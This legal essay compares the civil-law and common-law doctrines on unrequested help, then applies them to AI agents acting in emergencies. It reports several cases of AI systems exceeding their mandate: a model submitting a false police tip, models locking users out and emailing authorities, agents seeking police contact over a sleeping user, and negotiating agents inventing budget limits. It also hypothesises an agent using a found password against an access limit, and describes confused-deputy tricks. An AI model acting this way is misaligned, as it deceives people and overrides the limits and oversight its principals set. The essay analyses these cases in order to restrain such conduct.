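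Courts have sometimes cited the value of kindness as a reason to refuse payment for unrequested help. Hanoch Dagan's *In Defense of the Good Samaritan* opens with an Oregon case. In 1880 a large load of lumber fell into the Columbia River at Dalles City while its owner, Savage, was away. Glenn, who was doing construction work for Savage, saved it with workmen he employed, then claimed the reasonable value of their services and his own. The Supreme Court of Oregon accepted that Glenn had probably benefited Savage, but rejected the claim because Savage had neither asked for the help nor promised afterwards to pay for it. The court feared that allowing such claims would lead to "ruinous litigation, and the overthrow of personal rights and civil freedom". It relied on an earlier New Jersey decision, whose judges had imagined strangers, "perhaps idlers, drunkards, and perhaps enemies", interfering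 in a man's business and then suing him. Those judges had also thought it wrong to turn a generous act into a demand for money.

How much payment encourages meddling depends on what it covers. Someone who spends €600 and recovers €600 gains nothing, and may lose the money if a court refuses the claim. An ordinary professional fee includes some profit, so an engineer who is short of work has a reason to look for cold greenhouses. The doctors and heir-tracers who made French and German judges more cautious had a similar motive.

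A large reward for success is most dangerous when the rescuer controls the risk, like the rogues Chief Justice Eyre worried about. The €2,000 reward is that high because honest rescuers fail seven times in ten. A man who secretly switches off the grower's heating and comes back before the plants are cold never fails, and he makes €1,400 each time. Wonnell's case for generous rewards therefore excludes rescuers who may have created the need for their own services. Refusing all claims would also stop the saboteur, but it would discourage honest rescuers too. Wonnell reports the view that courts dismiss rescuers as meddlers too often, which leads to too few attempts.

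The other worry, that a bill spoils the kindness, applies somewhat to Glenn's own labour but very little to his workmen's wages. A generous person may want no reward for giving up her night, but she still has to pay €600 for the heaters. Reimbursement lets people without spare money be generous too. Those who mean all of it as a gift can decline to claim.

A legislature that wanted more people to help could also order them to. Wonnell has doubts about such a duty except where helping takes almost no effort, such as throwing a rope to a drowning swimmer. A woman who knows she can be legally required to help at her own expense has less reason to own a generator, or to keep it where it might be useful. Repaying her does not have this effect, and because the grower pays for each rescue, he still has a reason to have his heating serviced.

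It is uncertain whether these rules change how often people help. The closest evidence concerns the American Good Samaritan statutes, adopted in all fifty states, which protect emergency helpers from negligence claims but do not pay them. *Negligence, Responsibility, and the Clumsy Samaritan* (Waisman, 2024) reports that critics have roundly attacked these statutes for failing to encourage doctors and ordinary people to volunteer. Waisman suggests that the statutes may survive anyway because it seems unfair to hold someone liable for helping clumsily when she had no duty to help.

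That does not settle whether repayment encourages people to help, and neither would comparing Germany with England, because the two countries differ in many other ways, such as insurance and emergency services. But a rule can only encourage people who have heard of it. Salvage companies and hospitals know what they can charge, while few people standing outside a neighbour's flooded house know about section 683, so the incentive argument is most convincing for professionals. For neighbours, fairness is probably the better argument, since it seems wrong that the only person who helped should also bear the expense.

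The encouragement rationale also depends on the helper having something to lose. Repayment matters only to someone who would otherwise be out of pocket, and the threat of damages only to someone with assets at risk. German law can forgive ordinary carelessness in an emergency because the helper must still explain what she did, hand over what she received and pay for gross negligence. If nobody had to answer for a bad intervention, the same leniency would encourage people to act without thinking.

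### The owner's own choices

The Oregon judges believed they were defending freedom when they refused Glenn's claim. Dagan (2024), however, argues in *Autonomy, Relational Justice, and the Law of Restitution* that restitution generally enhances autonomy. He sees private law as a set of fair frameworks in which people can deal with one another and direct their own lives, rather than as a means of protecting individual independence.

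The disagreement is partly about what freedom means. If it means that nobody enters the grower's greenhouse or bills him without his agreement, any intervention reduces it. But an intervention can protect his freedom if that means his life follows his own plans, since a man who has spent ten years breeding orchids gains very little from being left alone while they freeze.

The same idea limits what a helper may do, because the plans have to be the owner's. If the grower had found a virus in his collection and switched off the heating himself before he left, meaning to let the plants die, the calculation would still show an expected saving of €3,000. But it values the orchids at €10,000 because other people would pay that much. To the grower they would be worth nothing, and saving them would undo his decision. The hypothetical contract gives the same answer if the imagined grower has the real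 grower's reasons. The method fails when a court imagines an average grower instead because that is easier.

Respect for his choices also affects what he should pay. A reward for success leaves him with at least as much as he would have had if nobody had come, although he may have to sell some orchids to pay it. Reimbursement can leave him with dead plants and a €600 debt. So this justification tends to favour payment by results, while solidarity tends to favour repaying a neighbour who cannot afford to lose money seven times in ten. Neither seems strong enough to decide every case. According to the review *Restoring Restitution*, Dagan considers a general principle of restitution circular and prefers to ask how autonomy, utility and community bear on each type of situation.

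Utility and autonomy conflict most clearly when everyone is at home and could be asked. Suppose ten households live beside a river, and a flood wall costing €6,000 would save each of them €1,000. Each hopes the others will pay, so nobody builds it. Cooter and Porat (2019) note in *Torts and Restitution* that tort law usually makes people pay for the wrongful harm they cause, but restitution does not let them charge for benefits nobody requested, even though the economic argument seems to be the same for both. In a separate article, Porat proposes expanding the duty of restitution to overcome this kind of free-riding. One household might then build the wall and charge each of the others €600, leaving them all €400 better off.

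But one of the nine may refuse because he hopes to get the wall for nothing, and another because he would rather have a wet cellar than lose his view of the river. Both say no, and the builder cannot reliably tell them apart. Charging both makes the free rider pay, but it also overrides the other man's real choice. This problem does not arise with the absent grower, because he has given no answer for the neighbour to override.

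She does need to know something about him, though. A friend who has heard about the virus should leave the heating off. A stranger can rely only on what most growers would want, so she has good reason to keep the plants alive overnight and leave everything else until he lands.

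## Can an AI system fall under these doctrines as the law stands?

Suppose that when the pipe bursts, the neighbour is at the theatre with her phone off. At home she has an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools and accounts. It runs her heating and alarm, and it can make calls and pay bills from her bank account. At nine her doorbell camera picks up water running out under the owner's front door. The system rings the owner and then the neighbour, gets no answer from either, and books an emergency plumber, paying the €400 from the neighbour's account.

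The repair is as useful to the owner as if she had ordered it, but no human decided on it. Lawyers have written very little about whether anyone is an intervener in such a case. Most work on AI and agency law concerns systems that a user has told to do something, so answers about unrequested help are largely inferences from the codes and contract cases.

### Why the system itself cannot be the intervener

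A comment on section 1.04 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) states that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls this the apparent consensus but points out weaknesses in the comment. The words "at present" leave room for a different rule later, and the comment cites one article in support without mentioning earlier writers who disagreed.

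The rule exists because an agent must be able to hold rights and owe duties. Some writers reply that an agent needs very little legal capacity, because a child can bind her parents to a contract that would not bind her. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, answer that the child is a person and must still understand the task and agree to do it. If a father lets his daughter order groceries on his computer, she can be his agent, but the computer cannot.

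An AI system very probably cannot be an intervener for the same reason, since an intervener also has duties and claims, and Jansen describes her as a person. The neighbour's system cannot owe the owner damages for a cracked boiler, because it has nothing to pay with. It has no expenses to recover either, since the €400 was the neighbour's. A programmer can make the system send the owner a report and a receipt, but if they never arrive, the owner has no claim against the software. The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* argues, about ordinary agency, that programming a system to act dutifully does not create a legal duty.

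Section 682 of the German code is hard to apply to software by analogy. It reduces the duties of interveners who cannot make binding contracts, such as the neighbour's 15-year-old son, but the owner can still sue them in tort or unjust enrichment. The boy can be sued because he has been able to own property and owe money since he was born. If the section covered software, the owner would have the same two claims against something that can own nothing.

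Seng and Tan also argued in 2021 that AI systems had no real autonomy, because people set the goals and limits within which they work. Kolt thinks it is out of date to see a machine as simply responding to its programming, since AI agents can already deceive people and strategically withhold information. He seems to be right about the technology, but this does not undermine Seng and Tan's legal conclusion. However capable a system becomes, it cannot hold a bank account in its own name until the law makes it a person, and they think that would take legislation.

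A company, by contrast, is already a legal person. According to Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, several American states let an AI system run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a system paid the plumber from the company's account, the company could in principle be the intervener, with its own claim for expenses and duty to account. This is probably the closest an AI system can now come to the neighbour's position. The owner might not be much better off, however, since a company with only €50 in the bank could pay almost nothing towards the damage if the ceiling came down.

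### Attributing what the system did to a person

Courts usually treat a contract made by software as the act of whoever was using the software. The Restatement gives the example of a man who trains his dog to fetch beer from the local shop on credit. He has to pay for the beer, although the dog is not his agent. Seng and Tan explain that he has bought it through the dog, as he might through any other instrument. The official comments on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, treat software the same way. In the Singapore case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, one company's trading program bought cryptocurrency at plainly wrong exchange rates, and the Court of Appeal let the company keep it.

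The neighbour therefore very likely has a contract with the plumber, even though she knew nothing about it. It is harder to say whether she was managing the owner's affairs. Under the civil-law rules, that depends on whom she meant to act for, and at nine o'clock she intended to watch a play and may not have meant to act for anyone.

Gervais and Nay offer a way round this difficulty by arguing that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never been simply a report of what goes on in someone's mind. A Virginia court held a man to the sale of his farm, although he claimed to have signed as a joke, because he had seemed serious. Companies have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes that require intent. So a court can decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and can attribute that conduct to a human being or a company,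 without making the system a legal person.

They support this with two experiments. In the first, they told an AI agent to build a small web server and then caused one failure after another, such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, two systems negotiated a software licence 100 times. The systems reached agreement every time and regularly used tactics nobody had asked for, such as inventing a budget limit.

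Courts infer a person's purpose from this sort of persistence. But the researchers had given the systems their goals, so the experiments show only that software can pursue an assigned task in unexpected ways. The rules on interveners require a court to decide for whose benefit the software acts when nobody has assigned the task, which the experiments do not show.

For electronic contracts, Gervais and Nay find the necessary intention in the decision to use the system to make deals. The same method is workable when a neighbour's system intervenes, if the court looks at what the neighbour set the system up to do.

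### User, operator or developer?

At least three parties contributed to the repair. The neighbour used the system, a business operated it as a paid service, and a developer trained the AI model that the service runs on.

| | User | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to act for the owner? | If she set the system up to help him or people like him | If it offers such help as part of its service | Hardly ever |
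| Free of a mandate or duty? | Usually | Not if its contract with the user obliges it to help | Usually |
| Could claim expenses? | If she is an intervener and paid | If it is an intervener and paid | No, since it normally spends nothing |
| Could owe damages? | As an intervener, or for carelessness | As an intervener, or for carelessness | For a careless or defective design |

If the neighbour told the system in the autumn to deal with any emergency next door while the owner was away, she has a good case for being the intervener. She meant to help him, he had not asked her to, and the €400 was hers. It should not matter that she did not know about this particular leak, because German and French law do not require an intervener to know who the principal is, and she chose to intervene in advance by leaving standing instructions. She would then owe the owner notice, care and an account, whether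 she performs these duties herself or through the software.

A mistake by the system raises a further problem. Suppose the neighbour's system controls the owner's heating because he once gave her access, and it shuts the wrong valve. Under section 278 of the German code, a debtor is responsible for the fault of people he uses to perform his obligations, but software is not a person and cannot strictly be at fault. Hacker's *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* discusses applying the section by analogy to AI agents, as hybrids between people and tools. Without the analogy, the owner would have to prove that the neighbour herself was careless, for example by ignoring warnings that the system confused the two houses.

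Suppose she had set the system up only to protect her own home. She never chose to manage anyone else's affairs, so on the natural reading of the codes she is not an intervener. She still has to pay the plumber, and can claim only in unjust enrichment for what the repair was worth to the owner. This is a little hard on her, since she paid for a repair that benefited him. But if a court counted every unplanned act of her software as her own intentional intervention, she would also take on duties towards people she had never thought about. If she comes home at ten, reads what has happened and tells the plumber to carry on, she is managing the owner's affairs from then on.

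An American court would probably be less generous about her costs. Lorenzen writes in an older article, *The Negotiorum Gestio in Roman and Modern Civil Law*, that Anglo-American law allows a claim only to an intervener who acted from a sense of duty. Costs that her software incurred while she was at the theatre do not fit that exception very well.

The operator is a more plausible intervener if it advertises that its systems will also respond to emergencies next door, and pays for the first call-out itself. A company can intend to help people as a matter of policy without knowing about each leak. But if the neighbour pays €20 a month for a service that promises to deal with hazards in the adjoining houses, the operator owes her the plumber's visit, and under the DCFR that duty rules out a claim as an intervener. The operator would also have to show that its predominant intention was to benefit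 the owner, which is difficult for a business that mainly wants to keep its subscribers.

*Agents Aren't Agents* considers a similar allocation for ordinary agency, using a fictional literary agency whose AI agents send authors' manuscripts to publishers. It concludes that only the business can plausibly be the legal agent, with full responsibility for what its systems do. It also warns that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability or keep disputes out of court. Those terms may bind the neighbour, who accepted them, but the owner of the flooded house never agreed to them, so they should not limit his claims.

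The developer is the least likely intervener. It may have trained its model to help in emergencies, but nobody thinks a fire extinguisher manufacturer manages the affairs of every household that has a fire. The owner would instead claim that the developer had designed the system badly. Gervais and Nay report that American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so claimants had to prove negligence linked to a specific human error. In recent AI cases, courts have started to examine a system's design as they would a product's.

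### The owner's own AI agent

The position is different if the system belongs to the owner. Suppose he told his AI agent before he left to watch the house and spend no more than €100 on repairs. It finds the leak, cannot reach him, and orders the same €400 repair in his name.

The owner chose the system, gave it a task and let it deal with tradesmen, so the plumber can argue that the order was the owner's act, without relying on agency of necessity. The €100 limit was a private instruction, and a plumber who receives an ordinary booking has no reason to suspect it. Gervais and Nay reach a similar result through agency law. In their view, someone who lets a system represent him should bear the risk that it does more than he authorised, because he is often better placed than outsiders to know what it can do.

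Kolt quotes an objection by Simon Chesterman, who writes on AI regulation, that agency law may let users escape liability just when their systems behave least predictably. This is because a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. Treating the system as a tool avoids this problem, because a user cannot argue that his telephone lacked authority to call the plumber. That approach can be severe on users, though the law of mistake is one limit on their liability. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, another Singapore case that Seng and Tan discuss, a website automatically accepted orders for expensive laser printers at far too low a price, but the contracts later failed because of the seller's mistake. Similarly, a plumber who knew about the €100 limit should not be able to ignore it.

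In a dispute between the owner and the company that provides his AI agent, their contract comes first. He may be able to complain that the system exceeded the limit he set, or the company may have promised only to do its best.

None of this reasoning makes him liable when the neighbour's system orders the plumber in his name, because he did not choose that system, give it a task or lead anyone to rely on it. Only necessity could bind him, and only if the neighbour had authority that she could exercise through her software. English law would probably deny her that authority even if she rang the plumber herself, and leaving the call to software would not give it to her.

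### Agency law as a guide to design

Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to work out what can go wrong when someone hands a task to a system that has more information than they do. He does not ask whether agency law applies directly to AI agents. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by trading on a retail website. The instruction does not specify which methods are acceptable or when the system should ask for consent. A human agent must tell the principal facts that the agent knows or should know the principal would want, but Kolt points out that it is unclear what an AI system "knows" or "should know".

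Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, say that applying agency law directly is not the best way to understand or manage AI systems. They treat the law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and then look for technical ways to satisfy it. For example, to prevent a system from overspending, the bank's software interface can refuse any payment above €100. This is more reliable than threatening the system with damages, which deter only someone who has something to lose.

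They also want developers to train systems in the loyalty that human agents owe. *Agents Aren't Agents* is more doubtful about this, because an AI agent follows its user's instructions but also rules set by the company that trained it, the business that hosts it and the developer who adapted it, so its loyalty is divided from the start. An agent that always put its user's orders first would carry out illegal and harmful ones too.

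This work is useful for the owner's system, which should be loyal to him as its user. It is much less useful when the neighbour's system helps the owner, because he is not its user, and a system perfectly loyal to the neighbour might have kept the €400 in her account. Kolt comes closest to the problem when he argues that AI agents should take account of interests beyond those of their direct users. That would give the neighbour's system a reason to help the owner, but it does not establish which of the two people should pay.

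### Damage to outsiders

Imagine the neighbour's system also switches on a pump, which keeps the owner's cellar dry by sending the water into a third household's garden, where it ruins €700 of plants. That household was not in danger and nobody was helping it. Neither negotiorum gestio nor agency of necessity removes an outsider's claim for property damage.

A separate rule, which American lawyers call private necessity, may permit the damage but normally requires someone to pay for it. In *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Co* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading at Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. Its crew kept it tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The Supreme Court of Minnesota accepted that the crew had acted prudently, but made the shipowner pay because it had deliberately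 saved its ship at the dock owners' expense.

Section 904 of the German code has a similar rule. An owner must put up with interference with his property if it is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened damage is disproportionately greater than the damage to him, but he can demand compensation. Destroying €700 of plants to prevent €20,000 of damage to a cellar would probably qualify, but destroying them to protect a few empty boxes probably would not. The section does not specify who must compensate him. German courts generally hold whoever interfered with the property liable, and she may then be able to recover the money from the person she was helping, here the cellar's owner, as an expense of the intervention.

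The argument for liability is weaker when software started the pump. If a court regards the system as the neighbour's tool, she interfered with the garden and owes the €700 even if nobody proves she was careless. But the tool theory comes mainly from contract cases, in which someone had chosen to let a system deal with other people. A court may hesitate to extend it to a neighbour who set up her system only to look after her own house, since people are not automatically liable for everything their tools do. If the court declines, the gardener would have to show that someone was at fault, such as the neighbour for connecting the pump, or the operator for selling a system that could switch it on without asking anyone. Gervais and Nay's first experiment could help him against the operator, because a company that knows its system will keep looking for another way to reach its goal cannot easily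 claim that it could not have foreseen the system starting the pump.

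## What conditions would the doctrines set for an AI acting unasked in an emergency?

The neighbour and the third household can argue about who pays for the €700 of plants after the pump has run, but anyone who sets up such a system has to decide beforehand when it may act for a person who has not asked. Judges and legislators made negotiorum gestio and agency of necessity for people, and neither doctrine has a rule about software. The test below is an inference from them, and no court has adopted it.

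An AI system may act unasked for a principal if:

1. serious harm to him is imminent;
2. it has made a real attempt to reach him, and the harm will not wait for his answer;
3. it has no record that he refuses this kind of help;
4. no better-placed person is available and willing to act;
5. it takes the smallest step that will prevent the harm, and he can undo that step;
6. it tells him at once what it did; and
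7. it then stops and hands control back to him or to someone acting for him.

The first condition is stricter than civil law, which lets a neighbour sell an absent owner's ripe cherries. It is closer to the English cases, in which the London fur dealers lost because the furs would have kept. The English approach suits software better, because a system allowed to act whenever its help looks useful will find reasons to do so every day, and in nearly every case the principal could have answered a message first.

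An AI system can call, text and email within seconds, so it rarely has an excuse for not trying to reach the principal. It still has to try in a way he is likely to notice, and one call to a landline may work better than sixty messages to a phone on silent.

The third and fourth conditions come from Lord Goff, who required a bystander to respect the victim's known wishes and make way for the ambulance crew. Almost any informed human is better placed to act than an AI system, because she can go and look, may know things that aren't in any file, and can be held responsible for the result.

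The fifth condition combines Lord Goff's rule that surgeons should do only what cannot wait until the patient wakes with his caution about irreversible operations. Security agencies have taken a similar position for their own reasons. In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in other countries issued joint guidance on AI agents. As quoted by TinyFish (2026), it puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

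The duties to give notice and to wait come from section 681 of the German Civil Code. "Stop" means that the system takes no new steps. It must still look after what it has already done, just as a human intervener may not go home and leave the window open. If the system has turned off the water, it should keep the water off and keep watching until someone takes over.

A designer cannot copy the law's use of hindsight. A court judges an intervention afterwards with all the facts, which is how the neighbour who saved a house due for demolition lost her €400. A system has only the information it can get at the time, so its rules have to resemble the careful-intervener test that Jansen rejects. His objection still holds for the separate question of who bears the cost, so a system could meet all seven conditions and its user might still have no claim for the money the system spent.

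### A faulty job at 3 a.m.

Suppose a firm gives an AI agent access to its servers to monitor overnight jobs and write a report each morning. One night, a cleanup job meant to delete the 35 oldest of the firm's 400 daily backups keeps going because of a mistyped date. By 3 a.m. it has deleted 40 and is deleting two more every minute, so the last will be gone by 6 a.m. Neither the on-call engineer nor her deputy answers, and the office does not open until 8 a.m.

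The agent is in a better position than the neighbour, because the firm chose it and gave it a task. Under the American rule on emergencies, a human employee in its place could do what she reasonably believed necessary to protect what was in her charge. But the firm asked for a report, and the agent's access to the servers does not determine what else it may do with them. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* makes the general point that an account can have permission to use a tool even though the task does not authorise every use of it.

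The agent could pause the job, change the system's passwords and access keys, or rebuild the backup system from scratch.

| | Pause the job | Change the credentials | Rebuild the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The disk fills a little faster | Other jobs fail and engineers cannot log in | Hours of disruption, and traces of the fault may disappear |
| Can the firm undo it? | Yes, with one command | Only after someone obtains the new passwords | Probably not completely |
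| Can it wait until eight? | No | Yes, if pausing works | Yes |
| Does it pass the test? | Yes | Normally not | No |

How long the agent should keep ringing before it pauses the job depends on which backups are being deleted. The job deletes the oldest first, so during ten minutes of calls it would delete 20 backups from nearly a year ago, which the firm will hardly miss. If it started with the newest, the firm would lose almost three weeks of recent data in the same time. A reply after ten minutes would meet Lord Kingsdown's test for ship's masters, that an answer can come "within a time not inconvenient", in the first case but not in the second. In practice the agent can ring both engineers, pause the job, and keep ringing.

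The agent might be wrong about the job. Perhaps the firm had promised a departing customer to erase every copy of its data that night, and nobody told the agent. This is the same mistake as in the demolition case, but it does much less harm. An engineer can restart the job at eight, after a loss of five hours, whereas nobody can restore the backups if the agent wrongly leaves the job running. Reversibility matters so much here because it limits the harm that can come from not knowing an absent person's plans.

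Changing the credentials would also stop the deletions, but it could break the invoicing job, which may use the same password, and the engineer who wakes to the missed calls couldn't log in. Only the agent would then have access, when it should be handing back control. If the paused job keeps restarting itself, the agent should first try the engineers again. If they still don't answer, it can take the next smallest step and remove that one job's permission to delete.

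Like the plumber's offer to replace the rest of the pipe for €900, rebuilding may be a good idea, but once the deletions have stopped it can wait for someone to decide. A rebuild could also overwrite the records that would show the firm what went wrong.

The agent should message the engineers to say what it detected, when it paused the job, how many backups are gone and how to restart the job. After that, it should only check that the pause is holding.

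Suppose the firm had allowed the agent to read files but not to change anything, and the agent finds, in an old document, an administrator's password that would let it pause the job. The agent should treat the limit as a refusal and go on ringing people, even if the backups are lost. A lawyer might argue that the firm was not thinking of disappearing backups when it set the limit, just as the owner who wrote "Nobody is to enter this house" was not thinking of burst pipes. The argument is weaker here because a firm limits an agent's access largely to avoid depending on the agent's own view of when an exception applies. A firm that dislikes this result can give the agent permission to pause jobs and nothing else.

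### The October 2026 guidance on uninstructed actions

US agencies would now call the agent's use of the password a "control incident". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October by the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and they either define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action.

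The definition of a control incident has no exception for actions that help. If the agent logs in with the password it found and saves 360 backups, the firm has probably still had a control incident. The document's examples include unauthorised communications with outside parties and unauthorised financial transactions, and the neighbour's system did both when it booked and paid a plumber. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes the issue as whether the agent "departed from its mandate". A civil lawyer would first ask much the same question about an intervener, and would then ask whether the departure was useful.

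None of this makes helpful intervention unlawful. The practices are voluntary. They may also apply to companies that use such agents, but The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the cybersecurity agency as directing them particularly at systems that are not yet public and have reduced safeguards. The agencies also advise operators to give agents clear limits and "rules of engagement", and to adopt a policy setting out the intended response to defined scenarios. If the firm's policy requires the agent to pause any job that deletes more than it should, the agent is following instructions when it pauses, and nobody needs a doctrine of necessity to justify it.

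The later practices resemble an intervener's duties to report and account. According to The Vanguard USA, operators should preserve what investigators will need and check that their containment works before they restart an agent. The agencies also list coordination with affected parties as a separate practice.

An incident in Philadelphia shows how slow notice can be. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent a false witness tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. It was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages in an automated test, and there was no emergency. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The police system had flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered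 the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, and the police called the delay unacceptable. The sixth condition is hard to satisfy if the people who run a system don't know what it has done.

### Two agents and a sleeping user

In October 2026 newspapers reported a case close to the situation in the test. The only source is the user's own post of 2 October on the social network X, which included screenshots. The user, who goes by "Grok's Therapist" and claims to be an AI researcher and ethicist, had two AI agents running on a laptop. Both used OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can read files and send messages. The user had been ill for several days and had told the agents so.

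According to the post, which NDTV's *I Love You* (2026) reproduces, the user, who had a cold, went to bed and fell asleep without telling the agents. At about eleven that night, one agent messaged the other to ask whether it had heard from the user. Over the next six hours they sent more than 60 messages, searched the laptop for contact details, found the user's home address and looked for a way to alert the emergency services. Heute's *KI-Agenten sorgten sich um schlafenden User* adds that they looked up the sheriff's office number but could not call it or complete the emergency services' contact forms.

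If the account is accurate, the agents had very little evidence of an emergency. An ill person who is silent for six hours at night is usually asleep, though illness and silence can also point to a collapse. Heute also reports that the user had mentioned the illness to explain why they would be using the agents less, so the agents had reason to expect silence.

The messages count as an attempt to reach the user, but after the first few, sending more to the same unread inbox added almost nothing. One message asked the user to react with an emoji if they saw it, which is a sensible request if the user is awake.

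Searching the files for an emergency contact is easier to defend than trying to call the police. The contact is a better-placed person in Lord Goff's sense, since a sister or a neighbour may know that the user always sleeps late after a fever, and can knock on the door. A visit from either is also a smaller step, because officers who get no answer may have to decide whether to break down the door, and a forced entry can't be undone.

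The Tribune's *60 messages in 6 hours* reports that the user has since given the agents the ability to make calls. This looks like advance approval from someone who knew what had happened, but it doesn't specify whom they may call or when. An instruction such as "If I don't answer by noon, call my sister" would specify both.

### How many alarms would be false?

The sleeping user was one false alarm. A system that watches many people will produce mostly false alarms even if it is very accurate, as the following invented numbers illustrate.

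Suppose a real emergency happens once in 100,000 monitored days. The system detects 99% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days, it will almost certainly detect the one real emergency, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms (99,999 × 0.01). So when an alarm goes off, there is about a one in a thousand chance that the emergency is real.

If the system first asks the person whether he is all right, and this resolves 95% of the false alarms, about 50 false alarms remain for each real emergency. Each person would get an unnecessary question every hundred days, or three or four a year, which most people would probably tolerate. Asking first would reduce the number of times the system sends someone to his door for no reason from three or four a year to about one every five and a half years.

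The 95% figure is optimistic at night. Asking works because people who are fine usually answer, but they don't answer when they're asleep. If asking resolves only half of the false alarms at night, 500 remain for each real emergency. According to the user, the OpenClaw agents asked repeatedly and learned nothing, because silence was to be expected whether the person was asleep or in an emergency.

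The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. If there are 50 false alarms for each real emergency, a step is worth taking on average only if it does at least 50 times as much good in a real emergency as harm in a false alarm. If the same odds applied to the firm's servers, a €20 pause would be worth it if it saved more than €1,000 in a real emergency, while a €5,000 rebuild would have to save more than €250,000.

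An ambulance outside a sleeping person's house is unavailable to someone whose heart has stopped, and who never agreed to take part. That risk counts against making 50 wasted ambulance trips to save one life, even if the trade might seem fair by this measure. People who have twice been woken by police at the door may also switch the system off, and it will then be unable to detect a real emergency.

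### Crash calls and trusted contacts

Some phones, watches and cars automatically call the emergency services after a serious crash. A phone usually sounds an alarm and starts a countdown first, during which the owner can cancel the call. The countdown is a version of the second condition that takes only a few seconds. It works better than a message at midnight because an unhurt driver will normally notice the alarm and cancel, so silence after a violent impact is real evidence that something is wrong. The call also only summons people who can decide what to do.

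Chatbot providers have less to go on, since they have only a user's words and not a physical impact. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adult users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, name one person whom it may alert if they seem to be at risk of suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the procedure. The contact has to accept within a week. If automated monitoring picks up a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then read the exchange, and if they agree that there may be a serious concern, the contact receives a short message. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.

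The trusted contacts procedure in ChatGPT meets most of the test. The user is told first and has a chance to act, a human decides whether to alert the contact, and the contact is someone the user trusts. The alert gives only the general reason and contains no transcript, so the intervention is small, although the disclosure cannot be undone. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the feature is not an emergency service and that an alert may not reflect what the person is going through.

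A feature that alerts a contact the user chose in advance is hardly unrequested help in legal terms, because the user agreed to it. That advance consent is probably its main strength. A person can decide while well whom he would want told about a crisis, so nobody has to work out his presumed will during one. But the feature does nothing for people who never set it up, and they may include many of those with nobody to name.

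### Objections

A separate test for unrequested help may seem unnecessary if users can give instructions in advance. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp from an industry group that works on digital identity, comes close to this view. It calls for systems to check, when they act, whether the person behind an instruction can still change or withdraw it. Under this approach, a system that cannot confirm its authority should normally do nothing, and people should design and justify any emergency exceptions beforehand.

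This is partly right, but people often misjudge what they have allowed. Mint (2026) reports that an AI agent made by Meta accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer the reviewer's pickup address. The reviewer had chosen "Always" when the agent asked for permission, but thought it would still check with him about offers. Instructions also can't help the owner of the flooded house, who never dealt with his neighbour's system. The test is useful as a guide for writing instructions and as a fallback where there are none.

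Emergencies are also easy to fake. A thief could message the neighbour's system, claim to be the owner's doctor, and ask for the alarm code because his patient has collapsed inside. Security specialists call a trusted system tricked by an outsider a "confused deputy". TechInformed notes that the records may look legitimate because the system acts under its own trusted identity. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of earlier tests in which a model, faced with serious wrongdoing and told to take initiative, locked users out of systems or emailed the police and the press. Anthropic warned that such a model could go wrong if users gave it incomplete or misleading information.

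The fifth condition gives some protection, because a thief gains little from a system that will only turn off the water and ring the owner. But a burglar could still fake a fire alarm to make the system unlock the door, and an intruder on the firm's servers might fake an emergency to make the agent pause a security scan. A system should therefore confirm an emergency through a source that the person reporting it does not control, such as its own water sensor.

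Scale is a further difficulty. A neighbour who misreads a silence wakes one household, but a system with a million users would, at the invented rates above, meet ten real emergencies and raise 10,000 false alarms every day. Asking first would reduce the false alarms to 500. The errors may also happen at the same time, because every copy runs the same software. If an update makes sleeping people look unresponsive, the emergency services could receive calls about all of them on the same night. An operator can limit this by trying a change on a few users first and requiring staff to approve each call above a daily maximum.

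German law's leniency towards hasty helpers excuses human impulses, so it does not suit an AI system, which has none. The threat of damages cannot deter the system either, because it loses nothing when it is wrong. Bucci and colleagues observe that consequences can attach only to the person or institution behind an agent. Which of them is liable is uncertain under present law, but a legislature could choose the operator. If the operator had to pay €100 for each unnecessary call-out, 500 a day would cost it €50,000, and it would soon find ways to reduce them. The charge would also give the operator a reason to keep the system silent in doubtful cases, so it should not be set much above the actual cost of a false alarm.

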